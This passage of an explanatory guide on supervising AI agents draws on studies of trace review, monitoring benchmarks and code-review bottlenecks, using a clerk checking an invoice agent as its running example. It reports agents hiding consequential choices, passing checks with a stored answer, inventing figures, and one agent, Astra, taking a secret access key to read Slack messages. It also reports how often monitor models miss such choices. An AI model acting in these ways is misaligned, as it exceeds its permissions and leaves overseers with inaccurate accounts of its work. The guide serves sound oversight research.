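| Five visible steps, catching 80% of errors; five hidden steps unchecked | 73.6% | 500 | 20 |

If a supervisor can check only half of the agent's steps as they happen, the success rate falls from 90 to about 74 per cent. If hidden steps prevent her from tracing a fault that she finds at the end, she has to redo about 70 per cent more work than if she could trace it.

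Checking every step takes ten times as many checks as checking only the final result, so it isn't always worthwhile. If a step takes an hour to redo and all checks take equally long, checking every step saves time overall only when each check takes less than about five minutes. This estimate assumes the supervisor can locate the error, and it doesn't account for the extra wrong results that a final check misses.

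Reviewers also have to examine each step rather than approve it out of habit. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, checking all ten steps would raise success from 60 to only 64 per cent. This is an illustration, because the testers were looking for a different kind of fault.

These calculations rely on two assumptions that don't hold in real jobs. The first is that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The second is that any uncorrected error makes the final result wrong.

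One misunderstanding can affect many steps at once. If the agent misreads "September's invoices", the collection, matching and payment steps may all be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, a misreading spoils all ten steps in 5 per cent of jobs and nothing else goes wrong, so 95 per cent of jobs succeed. Each step has the same average error rate as before, but the errors are concentrated in a few jobs, where every step is wrong.

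Errors also cause later errors, as the note about duplicates did, and these add to the damage after the first mistake. The 59.9 per cent figure still holds if each step has a 95 per cent chance of success when all the earlier ones were right, because the calculation only concerns jobs with no errors so far. Sometimes a later step instead exposes an earlier fault, for example when two totals disagree.

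Checks can also miss the same error. If Marta accepts "confirmed duplicate" during the matching, she will probably accept it again at the end. Errors that survive the earlier checks are likely to be harder to see, so it would be a mistake to assume that a final check will catch half of them.

### How well monitors find hidden choices

If people can't read the whole record, another AI model could read it for them and point out the choices they should know about. AgentMonBench, the benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), tests how well models do this in software work.

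It looks for choices that affect the goal, the constraints or the meaning of the result and that the user would want to confirm, even if they are reasonable. The researchers label a choice as one the agent must disclose if the choice breaks an explicit constraint, changes what the task means, risks substantial rework or would probably change the user's decision. They label a lower-risk choice as only worth disclosing if it is easy to reverse but affects something like cost or quality. By these definitions, Marta's agent had to disclose the dropped invoice but could retry a database query without telling her.

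The benchmark has three sets of 100 examples. For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the instructions for existing software, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining instructions don't specify. For SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each program so that the code no longer matched its documentation but still passed all its existing tests. They confirmed each change with a new test. For FeedbackTrace, they took real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done, and cut the record just before the objection. The monitor has to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. Two human reviewers agreed on 92 to 94 per cent of the reference answers in each set.

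Eight models served as monitors. Each worked once with the raw material and once with a tool that grouped related evidence into a graph that linked the user's request with what the agent did and reported. The table gives their lowest and highest scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test set | Identifying the choice, raw material | Identifying the choice, with the graph | Locating the evidence, raw material | Locating the evidence, with the graph |
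|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SilentSwap | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

The scores aren't comparable across rows. In SilentSwap, for example, a monitor that correctly explained three of the five changes scored zero for identifying them. The evidence scores in FeedbackTrace are the easiest to interpret. With the raw record, even the best monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in only 55 per cent of sessions. Longer records were harder, and for three of the models the average fell from 67 per cent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 per cent in the longest.

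In the real sessions, three monitors that used the graph each failed on more than half of the decisions, and in every failure the relevant events were in the material the monitor had received. So even if a second model reads a complete log, it may not alert Marta to the dropped invoice.

False alarms are another problem. In a separate test, half of the examples contained nothing the user needed to know. Among real sessions, GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 54 per cent of those with a consequential choice and 16 per cent of those without one. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 and 84 per cent. If one job in ten contained such a choice, GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alarms per 100 jobs, five of them real, and Luna would raise 85, nine of them real.

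These figures may understate what current models can do, because the monitors ran with reasoning turned off or set to low. But the test may also be too easy, because FeedbackTrace includes only choices that a user eventually noticed and objected to. Models graded many of the answers, and the two graders sometimes disagreed about how good a monitor was.

Codex also used the graph tool to review its own work on the five test tasks, with some encouraging results. Codex checked for unsettled choices before carrying out a plan, and for unplanned changes and unsupported conclusions before reporting. With these reviews, it told the user about the stored answer, the unfair comparison and the contaminated training data. The researchers ran each task only once with the reviews and once without them, so the results show that the approach can work but not how reliably.

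### When testing the result is enough

Hidden steps don't matter if the result can be tested, provided that the test covers everything important, the agent can't pass it without doing the work, and the work does no harm along the way. Some tasks meet these conditions. For example, a person can confirm that a sorted list is in order and complete without knowing how the program sorted it. Marta would waste her time reading a trace for a task like that.

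SilentSwap shows how the first condition can fail. All 500 of its changes altered documented behaviour, yet the existing tests still passed. The researchers designed the changes to do that, so the set doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that ordinary test suites can miss such changes. The contaminated training data broke the second condition because a hidden step had made the test easier. The stored answer also broke it, because the program passed the check without contacting the service. The agent that invented figures for unreadable bills would also pass any test that checked only whether the spreadsheet was complete.

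Harm done in an intermediate step is harder to detect, because the result may be exactly what the user wanted. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes a fault in a program but removes an unrelated function. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A test of whether the notifications had stopped wouldn't reveal that Astra had done this.

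A test that runs after the bank has paid is too late to stop the payment. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends monitoring an agent more closely when the stakes are high, when its actions are hard to reverse and when it has more freedom to choose tools.

| Task | Is testing the result enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convert invoices to another file format | Yes, if the agent works on copies | A program can compare every field with the original |
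| Calculate the total of the payment file | Yes | Another program can repeat the sum in seconds |
| Repair a fault in software | Partly | The tests may not cover the behaviour that changed |
| Choose the better of two forecasting methods | No | The score depends on the data used and the number of attempts |
| Remove duplicate invoices | Not by looking at the file | Right and wrong removals both leave a tidy list |
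| Pay suppliers | No | The test has to come before the payment |

Marta can sometimes turn a "no" into a "yes" by adding a test. For duplicates, an ordinary program could list every delivery in the warehouse system that has neither a payment nor an exception. That would have exposed the missing invoice in September without her reading the trace. The list wouldn't show that the agent had written a note accusing the supplier of sending duplicates, so she would also have to check that file.

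## Checking the finished work

The agent has handed Marta a payment file, a list of 11 exceptions and a long trace. Checking every payment closely would use up the time the agent saved, so she should start with the checks that can reveal the most in the least time.

### Four checks in order

Like the procedure for reviewing a plan, this order is a rule of thumb, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

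1. Compare the result with the requirements. Marta goes back to the goal she wrote down before she saw the plan. The payments and exceptions add up to 399, not 400, so she knows in under a minute that an invoice is missing.
2. Go through the assumptions. She asks which of them would change a payment if it were wrong. The rule about duplicates would. She also looks for choices the agent made when information was missing, such as an estimated amount, because it may not have listed these.
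3. Check the sources or run tests. She uses records that the agent didn't write. Here, she runs the program that looks for unpaid deliveries, then opens the delivery record herself.
4. Read the steps that carry the most risk. Only now does she open the trace, at the points where the agent removed something, changed bank details, wrote to its own notes or sent anything outside the firm.

Each check narrows the next one. Once Marta knows the count is one short, she can search for one invoice instead of reading two thousand lines. The first three checks should take minutes, so she is still fresh when she reaches the trace. But if the agent has already emailed 30 suppliers, she should read those emails first, because a mistake in them gets harder to correct with every hour.

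### When to repeat the work instead of reading the trace

Most steps in an agent's trace don't help a person check its answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, reviewed 96 runs by web agents and marked every step a person would need to see to verify the answer. The runs averaged about 12 steps, and only three of those were evidence. The rest were mostly failed attempts, page loading and abandoned searches.

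The researchers then asked 14 people to check eight answers from an agent, half of which were wrong. For four of the answers, people had links to the sources and a list of the agent's steps. They reached the right answer in 42 of those 56 cases, and in 10 of the 42 they started by redoing the task in their own browser. Others followed the list of steps, repeating the agent's searches one at a time.

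For the other four answers, people used HANSEL, a tool that shows live copies of the pages the agent relied on, with its filters and search terms still in place. When they got the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 without it. They were right in 46 of 56 cases, compared with 42 without it, but that difference may be due to chance. They still failed to correct 9 of the 28 wrong answers. In a separate test, HANSEL found about 86 per cent of the pages that counted as evidence, so a user who looks only at the pages it selects could miss the one that exposes the mistake.

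Repeating part of the work makes sense when the part is small, has no side effects and gives a result that is easy to compare. Matching an invoice by hand takes Marta five minutes, only one more than checking the agent's match, and her result doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

She can use the same reasoning for a sample. If her trace is as long as the average coding session described earlier, reading it would take about two hours and 40 minutes, in which she could match 32 invoices by hand. If the agent got 20 of the 400 wrong, a random sample of 32 would include at least one of them about 82 per cent of the time. If it got only one wrong, the chance would be 8 per cent. A sample is therefore useful for finding a recurring mistake, but she needs the count to detect a single missing invoice. She should also draw the sample from the original 400 invoices, because the one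 the agent dropped isn't in the payment file.

Asking the same agent to repeat the work is less useful, since it will probably read its note about duplicates and make the same mistake. Repetition also can't settle some questions. To find out whether the agent opened confidential files, Marta would have to look at what it did.

### Ten wrong answers in twelve attempts

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier, and most of the researchers work at Microsoft.

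In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to answer a question about the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium question was how much a family of two adults and children aged five and two would save on four visits by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. The Magentic-UI user study used the same three tasks and may well report the same sessions, so the two reports don't count as independent evidence.

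The most common fault, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then. The researchers marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something different.

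People didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted the answer anyway. Another read in the log that the agent had added three items to the pizza order, but the basket in the browser contained two. Marta's third check is meant to catch that kind of error by having her look at the basket instead of the log.

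People's idea of a correct result also changed as they worked. Some added dishes to the order once they saw the menu, and others asked for a different format after seeing the output. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. The researchers adjusted their marking when people changed the goal.

Changing a goal can be sensible, since people learn what is possible by seeing a first attempt. But a considered change looks the same from the outside as lowering the standard out of tiredness. Marta can tell them apart by writing down the new requirement and her reason for it before she accepts the file. Leaving the three disputed invoices for October because the supplier has agreed is a considered change. If her only reason is that 399 is close to 400, she should keep looking.

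### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter ways to present a finished run. The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by lines. The citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links from its claims to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements, ticked those the agent had met, and then listed its assumptions. The full trace was always available. With each display, participants saw two wrong answers and one right one, and had to decide whether each was correct.

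| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification, but they also spent the longest on it. Each display had its own set of tasks, so part of the difference may come from how hard those tasks were. The times include thinking aloud and typing answers. After the sessions had begun, the researchers decided to also count "insufficient information" as a correct response for some tasks.

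People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the scores. Six of the twelve wrote at least once that they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps were much like those they would have taken themselves. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows what kind of step the agent took but not how well it took it. A box labelled "find the youth price" looks the same whether the agent read the price on the aquarium's website or guessed it. Marta would have the same trouble with "collect, match, remove duplicates, pay", because those are the steps she would take herself.

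But people also struggled when the display left the process out. One said that the specification tore the context apart, and participants went back to the full trace eight times when using it, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Somebody who sees only a list of ticked requirements can't tell where a figure came from or which later figures depend on it. Seeing the process helps people find the step that produced a doubtful result, but a sensible list of steps isn't evidence that the agent carried them out properly.

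Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. The specification was the only display that showed this. Marta can ask for a list of every record the agent searched for and didn't find, and what it did instead.

A later experiment was more favourable to diagrams. For *From Review to Reuse* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues built a tool that turns a completed run into an editable diagram of its steps, the files they produced and the connections between them. Twenty regular agent users reviewed runs that contained errors, some made by the agent and some already in the prompt. They understood the runs better and detected more errors with the diagram than with only the prompt-based view.

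The two results are compatible, because this experiment compared a diagram with no diagram, while the Microsoft researchers compared a flowchart with other summaries. Wu, Wang and colleagues also found that people succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence. So a diagram can help people find the evidence, but they still have to look at it.

### A faster check that caught no more errors

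The Microsoft researchers combined the best parts of their designs into a new interface. It placed the requirements and assumptions next to the trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
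|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* measures how large a difference is compared with how much the results vary. Researchers calculate it by subtracting one average from the other, dividing by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the results) and shrinking the answer slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For the time taken to find an error, the difference is 230 − 271, or −41 seconds, and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds. Dividing gives about −0.67, which the correction reduces to −0.65. The minus sign means that people found errors faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8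 large, but these labels don't establish whether saving 41 seconds matters in practice.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For time, the interval runs from a very large saving to a slight slowdown, so the study doesn't establish that the new interface is faster. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so "no meaningful gain" means that the study didn't detect one, and a larger study might. Of the three intervals, only the one for the increase in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. That comparison rests on only 11 missed errors with each interface, some from the same person.

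Correct judgements rose by 4 percentage points with the new interface, from 35 of 48 to 37 of 48. But the published figures imply that people still caught only 13 of the 24 wrong answers, the same number as with the ordinary trace. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

One reason may be that the researchers prepared the ticks and highlights by hand, based on the agent's own account. If the trace falsely stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the extra confidence. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. Because they were free to use a browser, many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

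A study of twelve people can show that a problem exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is in offices, especially when all twelve work in technology and are checking answers that don't affect them. Still, the HANSEL experiment, with different people and a different tool, also found that people saved time but did not clearly become more accurate. A firm that buys a better display should probably expect quicker reviews first, and should plant some known errors to find out whether its staff catch more of them.

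### How developers oversee agents

Experiments like these give people one finished answer and a few minutes to judge it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents in their daily work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The researchers sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

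| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control (before giving the agent a task) | Wrote standing instructions, limited the agent's permissions, listed things it must never delete | They felt they had little real control and knew little about how the agent worked |
| Co-planning (before the run) | Drafted plans with the agent, split the job into small tasks, wrote a key piece of code themselves | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
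| Real-time monitoring (during the run) | Glanced at the log, stopped the agent if it ran unusually long | Correcting it halfway often failed, so they had to start again |
| Post hoc review (after the run) | Read the changed code, ran tests, asked another model to judge the work | They understood the code poorly because they hadn't written it |

The chronological order partly reflects the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run. Developers rarely monitored agents in real time, perhaps because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. Developers talked most about reviewing finished work.

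Reviewing an agent's code was hard even for experienced programmers. One described their understanding of the code as superficial and had spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Another compared reading it to reading somebody else's handwriting. The agent also produced a lot of code, and whenever it fixed one fault, developers felt they had to review everything again because it might have changed something else.

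Marta can reduce this repeated work by collecting her corrections and sending them back together. When the new file arrives, she can run the quick checks on all of it and use a comparison program to find the payments that changed. If she asked for corrections to two payments and 19 changed, she can ask about the other 17.

How closely developers reviewed code depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues relied on them in meetings to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

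### Four shortcuts

The developers also took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether these were risky habits or ways of coping, then decided they were imperfect but necessary. They didn't measure how often the shortcuts failed, so the conditions below are based on reasoning and the evidence in earlier sections.

*Treating the plan as a record of the work.* Several developers reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. This assumption is sound if software forces the agent through the steps or a separate check confirms each one. Otherwise it fails whenever the agent departs from the plan or carries it out badly, as often happened in the experiment by He and colleagues. Marta's plan was for the agent to flag duplicates and remove none, but she can't conclude from this that it removed none.

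One developer argued that people could ignore the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured everything the designer wanted. This is a good description of when people can rely on passed tests instead of reading the code, but the condition is demanding. Somebody has to derive the tests from the requirements, and the agent must not be able to change them. If the agent misreads a requirement, such as "September's invoices", and writes both the work and the tests from that misreading, the wrong file will pass.

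*Glancing over the output.* Developers skimmed lists of changed files, function names and the agent's summaries. A glance is enough when a fault would stand out, such as a payment of €4 million to a stationery supplier, or when missing it would do little harm. It fails for omissions, because a list of 388 lines looks as complete as one of 389. It also fails when people only compare one part of the agent's account with another. One developer felt reassured when the changes matched the agent's stated reasons, but they can match even when the reasons are bad.

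*Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work.* One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month before. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". This reliance on the agent is reasonable when the work is easy to undo or when an outside test can check it without depending on the reader's knowledge. Otherwise, the only check is a reader who may not know enough to spot mistakes.

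Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 1 per cent, so an answer they agree on is right at least 98 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are right only 90 per cent of the time, the same as one agent alone. Using the same prompt makes shared errors more likely, because both agents receive the same ambiguous wording. Marta would learn more by giving the second agent the delivery records and asking what the firm owes.

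### What the experts rejected

Work can pass every technical check and still not be worth accepting. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has shifted from what the model was designed for. An agent received each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

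The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to strengthen a claim. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught all five errors.

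The experts rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing nearly impenetrable. In the paper on shifted data, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

Finding some of these problems didn't take an expert. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which anyone could have noticed by checking the requirements. The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. For example, one pointed out that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish the general claim. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance.

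The experts judged which faults mattered, while the AI reviews listed the fatal ones among many minor ones and mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear rejection. The agents treated the list as edits to make. They narrowed their claims and added caveats until the papers were honest but no longer said much, and never started again with a better approach. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. They stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

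The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have favoured their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. Because both papers were poor, we can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise bad work or reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol showed many of the same weaknesses, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

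Marta could get a similar list from an AI reviewer: inconsistent date formats, 14 rounding differences of one cent, a supplier's name spelled two ways, and a steel delivery with no payment. All four remarks are true, but a reviewer that doesn't know the firm might put the missing payment last. Marta knows that this supplier stops delivering when it isn't paid, so that remark alone is enough for her to refuse the file. If she asks the agent only to add the missing payment, it will do so and keep its rule about duplicates. She should reject the rule, have the agent delete its note, and ask it to redo the matching.

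## Keeping output within the capacity to review it

After the agent redoes the matching, Marta accepts the September file. Her director then gives agents to purchasing, expenses and stock control too. Marta still has to accept each finished job because she knows the suppliers. The agents can work in parallel and overnight, but she can carefully review only about ten jobs a day, so from then on a faster agent mostly adds to the jobs waiting for her review.

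Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose producing the work used to take 80 per cent of the time and reviewing it 20 per cent. An agent that produces it ten times as fast makes the whole job only 3.6 times as fast, and even an agent that produces it instantly makes the job only five times as fast.

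### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose λ jobs arrive on an average day and Marta can review μ = 10. In the simplest queueing model, the mean turnaround, from a job's arrival to the end of its review, is 1/(μ − λ) days.

| Arrivals per day | Share of time Marta is busy | Mean turnaround | Average number of jobs waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
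| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% | No stable average | Keeps growing |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day adds 19 per cent to the work but makes turnaround four times as long. Marta can't save spare time from a quiet morning for an afternoon when five jobs arrive together, and the busier she is, the less spare time she has to catch up. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by about 40 jobs in a working month.

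The model assumes that jobs arrive at random, independently of each other, and that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer takes the jobs in order. If every review took the same time, the turnaround at 9.5 arrivals would be just over one day instead of two. If the agents delivered everything at eight in the morning, the turnaround would be longer.

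The most doubtful assumption is that Marta reviews as carefully with 19 jobs waiting as with four. People can shorten a queue by reading less, so an overloaded reviewer may have no visible backlog.

### How one company absorbed the extra work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It counts pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that somebody normally reviews before they are merged into the main code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

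The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI.

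The company's total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. As a rough estimate, for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, 11 received no human review; after the increase, it produced 310, of which about 99 received none.

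| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Almost nine-tenths of the additional pull requests therefore got either a silent approval or no human review. Some of the silent approvals may have come from reviewers who read the code and found nothing wrong. But the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, which suggests that reviewers gave a fixed amount of close attention. Automated review covered much of the rest, and its share of pull requests rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

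The queue behaved much as the model would predict until the company let some work bypass it. He and colleagues measured how long the slowest tenth of pull requests took from first commit to completion. That time rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. But among pull requests with a human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Overall turnaround improved because fewer pull requests had to wait for a careful reader. Late in the study, the company also began to let software approve some changes.

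Despite all this, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers regard as essentially flat. The share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly.

Flat revert rates are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If weaker review had let through many plainly broken changes, developers would have reverted more of them. But somebody has to notice a fault before the change can be reverted, and the data don't include outages, security holes or code becoming harder to maintain. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers wrote 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults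 or new ones, though fixes were not disproportionately common after AI-written changes. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the company had changed how it decided what to merge.

Marta's equivalent of a revert is asking a supplier for money back. If she goes a month without doing that, the payments may all have been right, or a supplier may have been overpaid and didn't tell her.

This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so few firms should expect the same growth in output. Review is also thin in open-source projects, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds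 that people reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary pull requests in AI projects, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those with traces of AI. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate was already only about 50 per cent before agents arrived, and then fell below 30 per cent.

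Reviewing AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds didn't change, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge. If Marta's reviews took 20 per cent longer, she could handle only 8.3 jobs a day, and eight new jobs a day would be enough to raise turnaround to three days.

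### More code, few extra releases

Review is only one of the stages between writing software and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and review code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by as much as 180 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent.

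These two figures cover different tools. The 180 per cent includes agents that work unattended, but the researchers did not estimate releases for them because such agents can't publish software themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140 per cent, which is still far more than 30. With interactive agents alone, the gain was smaller at each later stage of development. Lines of code rose by 741 per cent, commits by 109, pull requests by 65 and releases by 20.

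Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that each stage still needs. They fitted a simple model of production to the results for autocomplete, the earliest of the tools, and estimated an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, so 0.25 means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. They call the model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive.

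The study doesn't show how much of the loss occurs in review. Developers also have to test and polish software and decide when to publish it, and each release may now contain more changes. More reviewing capacity might not help if nobody wants the output. The study found more new apps in three large app stores, but no increase in total use of new apps in their first three months. Before Marta looks for a quicker way to review the new weekly stock report, she should find out whether anyone reads it.

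### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review couldn't keep up. The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code.

Anthropic responded by having Claude read every proposed change before it can merge. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement from March 2026, describes a similar system that Anthropic sells to customers, modelled on the one it uses itself. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms and rank what remains by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. A person still decides whether to approve the change.

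After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent. The 54 per cent appears to include pull requests where the system itself commented, so the increase doesn't show that people were reading more closely. Engineers marked less than 1 per cent of the system's findings as wrong, which suggests few false alarms, assuming they bothered to mark them. Neither figure measures how many bugs the system missed.

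A later test comes closer to that. Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release. These bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers, so catching a third would be a useful addition to human review, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users. The result isn't a catch rate for bugs in general, because the test covered only bugs that people later discovered and that were serious enough to cause an incident. Anthropic doesn't give the number of bugs or say how many false alarms the reviewer raised in this test. The reviewer's warnings would also have prevented these incidents only if somebody had acted on them.

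### What oversight costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running an AI agent for customer service in banking. Payments for using the AI model make up another 20 to 25 per cent. Although the oversight figure is widely repeated, it applies only to that kind of agent. McKinsey presents both numbers as its own analysis, based on work with clients, but the article's text describes neither a sample of banks nor how anyone measured the reviewers' time. The oversight figure is a consultancy's estimate, and Marta's director shouldn't budget with it.

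An invented example shows how such a share can arise. Suppose experts review 15 per cent of an agent's runs, spend 20 minutes on each and cost €40 an hour. Oversight then costs an average of €2 per run. If the model costs 70 cents per run, oversight makes up 74 per cent of the total, even though most runs are never reviewed. If the model's price halves, the share rises to 85 per cent with no extra reviewing. A high share therefore doesn't prove that there is too much oversight, and a firm learns more from the cost of each fault its reviewers catch.

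### Five remedies for an overloaded reviewer

The most direct remedy is a second reviewer. In the queue model, with 9.5 arrivals a day, a colleague as quick as Marta would cut mean turnaround from two days to about an hour. Demirer recommends moving people towards the later stages of the work, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. But the colleague would need to know the suppliers, and the company that He and colleagues studied had 50% more reviewers and still fell behind.

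If Marta remains the only reviewer and the agents can finish 20 jobs a day, the firm has five other options. No study seems to have compared them directly, so this comparison relies on arithmetic and evidence about their separate parts.

| Remedy | What happens to the 20 jobs | Finished jobs per day that no person reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Limit work in progress | Agents finish 10 and leave the rest for later | None |
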